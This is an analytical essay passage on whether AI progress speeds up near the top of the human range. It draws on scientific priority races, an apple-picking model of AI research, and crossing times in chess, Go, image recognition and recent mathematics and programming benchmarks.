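Science seems to be even harsher than sport on those who come second, since people usually credit a discovery to whoever published first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what scientists lose when a rival publishes before them. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, because two teams can easily be trying to solve exactly the same structure.

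Journals in this field require researchers to upload each structure to a public database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein looked for structures that two or more teams had uploaded before seeing each other's results, and found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

Papers that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Most of the loss in citations came from publication in less prominent journals. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4%.

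Reputation also affected the split. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of their combined citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Scientists expected priority to matter much more than it did. In a survey, 822 structural biologists predicted on average that losing a race would reduce their citations by 59%.

Papers published first by a few months therefore received about 27% more citations than those published second, which is far from winner-take-all. But a scientist who is years late may get nothing, and a second paper that confirms the first may be less useful in other fields. The citation gap between these papers also understates the harm to the losers' careers, because their later work received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if they were new to the field.

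These races also suggest that a better measure of a discovery's value is how long the world would have waited for it without its discoverer. In Hill and Stein's races, the wait would have been a few months, because a rival had already finished. We can apply the same test to the AI in the first example, this time with human knowledge advancing too. If the human frontier starts at level 100 and rises by one point a year, while the AI still rises by ten, the AI passes it after three years and four months.

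| Difficulty of problem | AI solves it in year | People would solve it in year | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 120 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 130 | 6 | 30 | 24 |

The number of discoveries the AI makes first still jumps when it passes the frontier, but the time each discovery saves starts at zero and grows steadily. People were about to make the AI's earliest discoveries anyway. How far ahead of others someone made a discovery is therefore better evidence of unusual ability than how many discoveries they made first.

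Competing AIs show the problem with counting firsts even more clearly. Suppose a second company builds an identical AI that is always six months behind. It will solve every problem the leader solves, at the same pace, but never be first. If the leader shut down, the world would lose only six months of progress.

### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty's model also treats discovery as a search in which some can reach further than others. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, who both work at METR, wrote it to explain why AI agents were improving algorithms without replacing human researchers. Each possible improvement is an apple on a tree, at a height between 0 and 1. People can reach all the apples, but agents can reach only those below a height λ. Nobody aims at particular apples, and each unit of spending finds a fixed share of the ones that are still within reach. If the apples are evenly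 distributed:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending yields apples. The part beginning with λ counts the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the rest counts the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as cheaply as people do, so that λ = 0.6, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1. The best plan is to spend on agents until an extra dollar would find as many apples if spent on people. The model puts that point at:

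x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H))

With these numbers it comes after 0.36 units of spending, when the agents have picked half of all the apples. People would have needed 0.69 units to pick as many. Spending another 0.36 units on agents would bring in only a sixth as many apples as the first 0.36 did, because nearly all the apples left are out of their reach. So people take over, and each unit spent on them picks the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without agents.

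An agent of fixed ability thus causes a single jump in progress and no lasting increase in speed. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty very roughly estimated that jump as equal to a week of a professional's work in one passage and a month in another. Running an agent twice would not double the gain.

Some evidence from AI research fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together gave an improvement of around 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and Karpathy called them real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to cut training time, people had invented a new training method that saved 21%, while two improvements made with AI's help saved about 1% each. METR's agents ran short of good ideas on the same contest in July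 2026.

These results come from agents with a shorter reach than people. To see what happens when agents can reach higher than anyone else, Cunningham and Shetty make AI research itself the tree. Each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and the harvest makes the next generation taller:

next reach = β × (total apples picked − minimum needed to build a useful agent)

Once the agents' reach exceeds 1, they pick everything people could have picked, so human work adds nothing. Whether their growth then sustains itself depends on f, the density of apples just above their reach. A small increase in reach brings in f apples per unit of height, and each apple adds β to the next generation's reach. Each gain therefore leads to a larger one if β × f is greater than 1, while the gains shrink and growth dies out if it is less than 1.

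The frontier effect also appears in these equations. Below the human limit, people have already picked some share h of the apples, so extra reach brings agents only the remaining 1 − h. Growth there is self-sustaining when β × f × (1 − h) is greater than 1. If β × f is 2 and people have picked 90% of what they can reach, an extra unit of reach adds 0.2 units to the next generation's reach when it is below the human limit and 2 units when it is above.

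An AI could therefore depend on human researchers for its progress until it reaches the human frontier, and then start to accelerate on its own, even though neither its design nor the tree changes there. This is a serious problem for the view that the frontier effect is only a matter of measurement, because the change in the count of new discoveries would change how fast the AI itself improves.

But this result depends largely on two assumptions. First, the model assumes that people pick the same share of apples at every height they can reach. If they have left most of the highest ones, as in the variation with neglected problems, h approaches zero near the top and the change is gradual. Second, it assumes that apples are about as dense above the human limit as below it, which no one has measured. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version of the model as only a proof of concept.

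### Discoveries that nobody else could make

The best reply to the measurement view is that it explains the jump correctly but the jump still matters. A discovery that nobody else could have made adds to what the world knows, even if the discoverer's ability rose steadily. In the example where people advance by one point a year, the field solves ten new problems a year until the AI overtakes people and 100 a year afterwards, so progress becomes ten times as fast on an absolute measure.

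Passing the human frontier matters more in some activities than in others. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) contrasts mathematics with the board game Go. Professional Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative, and a proved theorem stays proved. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, had been open since 1859, so it is hard to argue that somebody else was about to prove it.

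*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts how far AI could speed up its own development. It treats improving the quality of AI researchers as equivalent to having more of them. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that some advances might be beyond any number of ordinary researchers.

The reader imagined a smart person who could memorise and understand the whole internet. This person would approach "the tree of ideas" from a new direction, and might easily find many ideas that other people could barely reach. We could then learn little about this person's first year of research from data on how quickly ideas have become harder for humans to find. This might happen several times, whenever a new AI became the most intelligent being in the world.

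Tom Davidson called this an interesting argument for expecting higher returns to intelligence above the human range than within it. He suggested looking for the effect among people. If it exists, researchers should benefit from it more the closer they are to the top, because fewer others can beat them to the discoveries within their reach. In the same discussion, he had made a new estimate from a survey comparing the median researcher with the best. Comparing the tenth-best with the best might show a steeper rise, and he guessed that this would increase his estimate.

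Comparing the best researcher with the tenth-best is a good idea but would be hard to do. Among a million people with normally distributed ability, the best is on average about 0.6 standard deviations, or nine IQ points, ahead of the tenth-best. Luck could easily hide the effect of such a small gap, and nobody can be sure who the tenth-best researcher is. Pay would be a misleading guide, because the superstar effect also makes it rise steeply at the top. A better study would estimate how long other researchers would have taken to make each person's discoveries.

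Comparing people with each other is also a weak test of the reader's argument, which depends on a new mind being different as well as better. The ten best human researchers have read much the same papers and learned the same methods. An AI that has read far more than any of them could make discoveries they all missed, even if its general ability were no greater than theirs. If so, a comparison among people would underestimate the effect.

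However, Davidson and Houlden note that weaker systems may already have made the easiest discoveries by the time AI can fully automate AI research, which would reduce the effect of full automation. A new AI's lead has to be measured against everything that people and older AIs have already done. If developers release a slightly better model every few months, no model will find a large supply of discoveries that earlier ones left untouched.

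Passing the frontier may also do little for fields where thinking is only part of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are elsewhere. If thinking and laboratory work each take up half of a project, an AI that thinks ten times as fast shortens the project by only 45%. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without any experiments.

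Better thinking can sometimes reduce the testing needed to innovate. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025), Cunningham compares innovation to searching a landscape for its best point. If every point's value is random, intelligence doesn't help, because the only way to learn about a point is to test it. But if the landscape has a hidden structure, a mind that understands it can skip most of the tests. A superhuman AI could then make rapid progress even where experiments are slow.

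### A single harvest or a lasting gain?

A burst of discoveries at the frontier might be the start of a permanently faster pace, or it might be a backlog being cleared once. In the first example, the AI makes 100 discoveries a year only because its ability keeps rising. If its ability stopped at level 110, it would make 100 discoveries in total. A mind of fixed ability will run out of problems it can solve if the supply of problems is also fixed, however far ahead of everyone else it is.

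A lasting gain therefore needs a new supply of discoveries within the AI's reach. Better models could make harder discoveries, or discoveries could open up new problems or help improve the AI itself. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to bring a burst of discoveries, followed by a lull. With frequent releases, the bursts could merge into what looks like smooth progress. Human discoveries may also make new ones possible for agents, an effect their basic model leaves out.

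In *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao says that the space of mathematical problems is infinite, that there is no limit to their difficulty, and that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Even with an endless supply of problems, discovery can slow down if each level of difficulty takes much more ability than the last or contains far fewer problems worth solving.

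Several kinds of data would help to distinguish a harvest from a lasting gain.

| What to measure | If AI is harvesting a backlog | If the gain is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries after a model's release | A burst, then few more | A steady flow from model to model |
| Cost of each new discovery | Rises quickly | Stays level or falls |
| Problems that AI solves | Mostly old ones that few people had tried | Also new ones, and ones that many experts had failed to solve |
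| New lines of research from AI's results | Few | Many |

Lists of AI successes can't provide most of this information. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems their AIs have tried, how much each attempt cost, or how much mathematicians helped. A hundred solutions would mean something very different if they came from 200 attempts rather than 100,000.

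Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems then open on a public list, based on their interest and difficulty. Each of five AIs had to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer could check, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

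The test left out easier problems and had a small budget, so this low score does not show that AI had exhausted the backlog. The test will become useful when researchers repeat it. If later models solve many of the same problems for the same money, the range of problems AI can solve is growing. If a model solves a few and then no more with ten times the budget, it has probably solved the ones it can. Researchers would also need to add new problems of similar difficulty, because any fixed list eventually runs out.

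It is harder to find out whether AI's discoveries will speed up AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated how much AI software improves as research effort grows. Their estimates fall on both sides of the level at which progress would keep accelerating, and they consider the data very imperfect. They want companies to run experiments to get better answers.

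*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum commentary on Cunningham and Shetty's work, gives a reason to expect little from such experiments at first. As long as agents can't do every part of AI research, people will have to do the rest, and the agents' returns will diminish. Experiments run at that stage would show only short periods of progress, even if full automation later led to an explosion. The commentary still recommends preparing the experiments early, so that companies can run them cheaply once AI is close to doing the whole job.

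## How long did AI take to cross the human range in games and image recognition?

In games and image recognition, AI has gone from the level of human beginners to that of the best humans, and often well past it. AI had completed all the crossings covered here by 2018, with programs that each did one task. AI Impacts compiled most of the dates and bases its argument for a wide human range partly on this record.

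| Task | Starting level | Finishing level | Years | Pace near the best humans | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 | Level | Level until at least 2020 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Drew with the world champion, 1994 | 38 | Unknown | Perfect play in 2007 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 | Fast | Slower |
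| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | Fast | Slower |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialist, 1996 | Specialist, 2016 | 20 | Irregular | About specialist level in clinics |

The records for draughts and StarCraft are too sparse to show how steeply AI improved. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with Arthur Samuel's program, which appeared on television in 1956 and could reportedly beat novices easily. It ends with Chinook, which drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so the only way left to improve was to beat weaker players more reliably.

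For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) took the starting date from conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end point is a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional ranked about 13th on that year's circuit. That win doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best human, and how well it compares with people depends on whether the rules let it issue commands faster than a person can.

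### Chess ratings rose at a steady pace

The chess record is the longest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which had an Elo rating of perhaps 800, about the level of a beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above the human record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a diagram with no stated source. An older AI Impacts estimate, which leaves out the lowest levels, is that programs took roughly 40 years to go from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800.

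Between 1957 and 2006 the best program gained about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The pace barely changed after programs passed the best humans. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) likewise describes progress from the 1960s to 2011 as "strikingly linear".

Even the chance of beating the world champion rose slowly. A program that gains 43 points a year takes nearly 19 years to go from 400 points below the champion to 400 above, which raises its expected score against the champion from 9% to 91%. A relative measure can therefore rise gradually near the top human level if the underlying skill grows slowly enough.

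Engines have continued to improve. Chessdom's *New record* reports that the free program Stockfish rose from 3672 to 3707 on one rating list. The Stefan Pohl Computer Chess list put Stockfish 19 at 3905 in December 2026. The lists use different scales, so comparing them can't show whether the pace of improvement has changed since 2020. Pohl uses the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this far above people no longer have a realistic human rating. Carlsen, still the top human, was rated 2840 in May 2026 (Kingdom of Chess, 2026), 42 points below his 2014 peak.

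### How much does a doubling of computation buy?

Steady yearly gains came from exponential growth in computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the computing power used by chess programs rose by 38% a year from 1957 to 2019, doubling about every 26 months. A tenfold increase in computing power came with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling.

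The gains from compute look larger when measured by the odds of winning instead of Elo. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, the odds of winning rise as a power of compute. On the chess figures, ten times the compute multiplies those odds by about four, at any level of play. But better odds against humans are of no use once an engine already beats all of them.

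The 73 points reflect improvements in software as well as hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates the two by running old software on faster machines. A 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times the computation to match the 2021 version, while good home computers became about eight times as fast over those years. The software gains were therefore equivalent to five doublings of computation, and the hardware gains to three. The post attributes 30–50% of the progress in chess to compute, far less than the 88% of variation in ratings that Thompson and colleagues attribute to it using a statistical fit. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* cites a 2013 survey of six areas of computing, including chess and Go, in which gains from software were 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

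With the software held fixed, the slope looks very different. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* took Stockfish 8, made it play against copies of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated this 12 times. Grouped into three bands, the results are:

| Rating of Stockfish 8 | Increase in computation | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 to 2802 | 16-fold | 225 |
| 2802 to 3097 | 8-fold | 98 |
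| 3097 to 3302 | 32-fold | 41 |

Stockfish 8 gained the most per doubling below the level of the best humans, and its gains shrank from about that level onwards. This is the opposite of a steep rise near genius level. The pattern isn't universal among chess engines, however. Houdini 3 kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling until it was examining about four million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8 did so only until about one million.

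The experiment also shows that part of the 49 years was spent waiting for better software. Stockfish 8 on an ordinary computer from 1997 would have played at Kasparov's level, but the programs people actually ran on home computers didn't reach that level until around 2006. If good chess software had existed from the start, going from strong club player to world champion would have required only about 16 times more computation, or less than nine years of growth at 38% a year.

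### Go: a new method and a bigger budget

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion. The start is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments, so their levels are informed guesses. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* says the crossing took twenty years if counted from programs that were worse than children playing under a heavy handicap, but six months if counted from the first win over a professional in a fair game.

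DeepMind's programs were responsible for the last part. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions of AlphaGo:

| Version | Public result | Elo | Gain per month since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
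| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

Thompson and colleagues calculate that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. The first and last versions of AlphaGo were 2,041 points apart, so the program made 24 years of ordinary progress in two. Thompson and colleagues rate the best human, Shin Jinseo, at about 3,800. AlphaGo's monthly gain was about the same on either side of that level, and then it fell. Progress was also already fast well below that level, since an earlier program, Crazy Stone, was rated only about 1,900. The monthly figures are rough, because DeepMind finished each version some time before the public saw it, but they don't suggest a special acceleration at the level of the best human.

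Part of the initial jump came from spending. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match in October 2015. A surge like this makes progress over time look steep even if the gain from each doubling of computing power hasn't changed. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power took about seven years at the historical rate. A company that bought the same increase in one year would get seven years' worth of hardware gains in that year, then return to the old pace unless it kept multiplying its budget.

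Deep Blue, an earlier example, beat Kasparov in 1997 with 480 specialised processors, about nine years before programs on home computers passed the highest human rating.

Spending can't explain the later jumps in Go, because the hardware used during play shrank. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, but Master and Zero each used four of those chips. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the gain mainly to a better algorithm. Silver and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training different network designs on the same games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. At the average rate for Go programs, gaining 1,200 points would have required almost five tenfold increases in computing power.

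When researchers switch to a better method, a graph of the best program's rating jumps from the old method's curve to the new method's higher one, even if neither curve is steep. If the switch happens to come near human level, the graph will look like a steep rise there, but the timing depends on when somebody invented the method.

The crossing can look even faster when measured in training time instead of research time. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of playing against itself. Its rating rose smoothly, without a leap at the level of the best humans. But the 36 hours don't include the decades of work on Go programs and neural networks that made the training run possible.

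The same run contains a small example of the frontier effect. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals had long known, and later tended to play variations that nobody had played before. It also learned in an unusual order, picking up "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn as beginners, only much later in training.

The top of the human range in Go kept rising after AI had passed it. The essayist Henrik Karlsson connects an improvement among human players with Leela Zero, a free Go engine that let them study its reasoning about each move.

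### Image recognition: three years, then a slowdown

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program chose five of 1,000 categories for each picture and scored a point if the correct one was among them. Five people without special training tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. The best available result for a person who had studied the categories first was 5.1%.

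The winning program's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to about 16%, overtaking the untrained people. Microsoft's programs passed the trained person in 2015 and had reached 3.6% by December. In proportional terms, the error rate fell by 8% in the year before AlexNet, then by roughly 40% a year until the end of 2015, and then more slowly. Progress therefore sped up at about the level of an untrained person and slowed after AI had passed the trained one.

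Three years is a short time, but it counts only from AlexNet, and researchers had been working on image classification for at least 14 years before that. Effective compute was also rising quickly. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, while hardware became about 11 times as efficient. Together, these gains made a fixed budget go nearly 500 times as far.

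The slowdown may reflect the test more than AI's ability. In his independent study *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Asher Ellis reports that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. He cites an error analysis that found only 43% of the mistakes made by a leading program in 2016 were the program's fault. The others included cases where the label was wrong or the program had chosen another category that fitted the picture just as well. A reader of the study added that people wrote the labels, so a perfect score means only perfect agreement with human judgement. On a test like this, measured progress flattens out near the top of the human range even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

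Ellis also found that people and programs made different mistakes. People confused similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or didn't know that the right category existed. Programs failed on pictures that required context or abstract understanding, and could label a statue of a man as a man. A program could therefore make fewer errors overall, because it identified more breeds correctly, and still fail on pictures that any child would understand. Kolbeinn Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later retest that allowed several correct labels per picture. On objects rather than living things, the median person scored 99% and the best program 95%, so the date on which AI passed humans depends on the mix of pictures.

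Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is harder still to place on one line. Doctors judge a test for it by its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it correctly clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives these results:

| Source of diagnosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
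|---|---|---|
| Average eye specialist | 82% | 95% |
| Program, 1996 | 88% | 84% |
| Program, 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program, 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 98% | 93% |

The first program caught more disease than the average specialist but raised more false alarms. Later programs appear to get worse before Google's does much better, but different teams used different sets of images, so the figures don't show a reliable trend. Johnson says crossing the human range took about ten years, but the first and last programs are twenty years apart. The improvement didn't continue in clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the 2018 trial of the first system that US regulators approved. In Thailand, another system matched specialists but rejected 8–39% of the images as too poor to read.

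### What the crossing times can support

AI took decades to cross the human range in most of the games, which counts against the strongest version of the narrow-range hypothesis, in which AI passes from the weakest human to the best almost at once. The record does not support the steep-top hypothesis either. Progress in chess was steady near the top, and progress in Go and image recognition began to accelerate well below the level of the best humans.

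The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Most of the cases are games with fixed rules, where a program can practise endlessly and the result is always clear. None required a discovery in physics, the subject of the argument about Einstein. General ability could rise at a different rate from skill at these tasks.

The starting levels also aren't comparable. A chess beginner has a rating of 800, an ImageNet beginner is one of five people drawn from AI Impacts and their friends, and the eye programs started close to specialist level. Ellis measured the 18 years limit poker took to go from a "better than average" program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson went from the level of weaker champions to above the best one in only two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that getting there from beginner level would have taken at least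 a decade.

Training also widens the human range, but it doesn't fully explain why AI crossed it slowly. At 43 points a year, AI takes about 16 years to climb from a chess rating of 2200, roughly professional level, to Carlsen's peak, and everybody in that range has trained hard.

Listing only completed crossings also creates a bias, because it leaves out tasks on which AI was still far behind, and these may be the slowest. Ellis also studied manual dexterity, for example. Engineers had been building humanoid robots since at least 1972, but machines were still well below human level when he wrote.

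This record could still be consistent with more general AI crossing the human range quickly. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace suggested that human-like minds might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. She put the gain for chess programs at 30–60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, and very roughly estimated 300 points for a doubling of human brain size. The second figure depends on weak correlations between brain size, intelligence and chess skill, and a bigger brain isn't the same as a faster computer. Gains that large also aren't clearly unique to brains, because Stockfish 8 gained 200–335 points per doubling at its lowest levels.

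The larger uncertainty is how fast the inputs grow. The computing power behind chess programs grew 38% a year, or about seven-million-fold over the 49 years they took to cross the human range. If developers instead increased computing power tenfold every year, the same growth would take about seven years.

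## Did language models speed up as they reached the best humans?

Language models are close to that second case, because developers have multiplied their computing power far faster than chess programmers did. They are also more general than game programs. They went from ordinary to world-class results in mathematics and programming contests in under three years. If capabilities rise steeply near genius level, progress should have sped up as the models approached world-class results.

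### Mathematics: from school contests to open problems

The MATH benchmark is a set of problems from school competitions. According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, a doctoral student in computer science scored 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, scored 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 42% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

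o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. In July 2025, reasoning systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, enough for a gold medal, though a few of the students did better.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Mathematicians wrote its 50 problems and know the answers, but keep most of the problems private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, even a typical problem from the easier tiers can take a specialist hours.

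| Model | Released | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
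| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 98% |

The launch score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI published the other scores.

The biggest jump, between March and April 2026, may be due more to the test than to the models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 of the problems in June and removed another seven. If no model could get credit for those 19 before the changes, only 29 of the 48 private problems could be answered successfully. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would then be 62% of those 29, instead of 38% of all 48. The 62% is an upper limit, since some of the errors may not have prevented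 a model from getting credit.

Smaller factors also affect the scores. From November 2025, Epoch AI let models write ten times as much text per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different ones in total, so scores depend partly on luck. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

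Scores on a test like this follow an S-shaped curve, so the odds of success show the pace of progress better than percentages do. The odds of solving a problem rose about twelvefold in the eight months from July 2025 to March 2026. On the corrected test, they rose about thirteenfold in a little over four months. This suggests that progress sped up near the top, but the evidence is weak because Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and one more mistake would have halved the thirteenfold figure.

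In 2026 AI also began solving famous unsolved problems, several of which Adamczewski and Bloom list. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found using Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

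Then in September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

### Programming: fastest in the middle

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its contestants with a system similar to Elo. OpenAI has published these results for its own models, the last of them in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025):

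| Model | Announced | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Below 5th |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

At the end of 2024, o3 was still nearly 1,300 rating points behind the best contestants, who had ratings near 4,000, even though AI had crossed almost all of the human range when measured by percentile. The ratings of the top 0.2% of contestants spanned almost as many points as the gap between o1-preview and o3.

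In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. A team contest isn't directly comparable with a Codeforces rating, but the dates give a rough idea of the pace of progress.

| Stretch | Mathematics | Programming contests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to expert | 18 months, from GPT-4 to o1 on MATH | 3 months, from o1-preview to o3 |
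| Expert to the best contestants | 10 months, to IMO gold | 9 months, to the ICPC result |
| The best contestants to beyond | 10 months, to the unit distance result | Unknown |

In programming, AI gained almost 1,500 rating points in the three months before December 2024, then took nine months to gain a similar or smaller number. Progress was fastest in the middle of the range, which counts against the steep-top hypothesis. The mathematics column is harder to interpret because nobody knows how far apart its milestones are, and because the best school-age competitors are not the best mathematicians.

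A contest can't show how far beyond people an AI is if the AI solves every problem. AIs still have room to improve at paid work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### The speed-up came in 2024

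Tests that cover many models show the pace more clearly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. The curves included a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted each measure best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves fitted each measure almost as well, so in April 2026 the data could not rule out a gradual steepening.

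The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML tests models on unusual programming tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. A change would also have been hard to detect, because there was only a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

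In an update using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because non-reasoning models also sped up. Their best score rose by only about 2 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then by about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

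Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the speed-up in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the speed-up in METR's time horizon to October. Epoch notes that developers made several changes in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. We can't say which of these caused the speed-up. But it began when the best models were still well short of specialists, so reaching genius level did not cause it.

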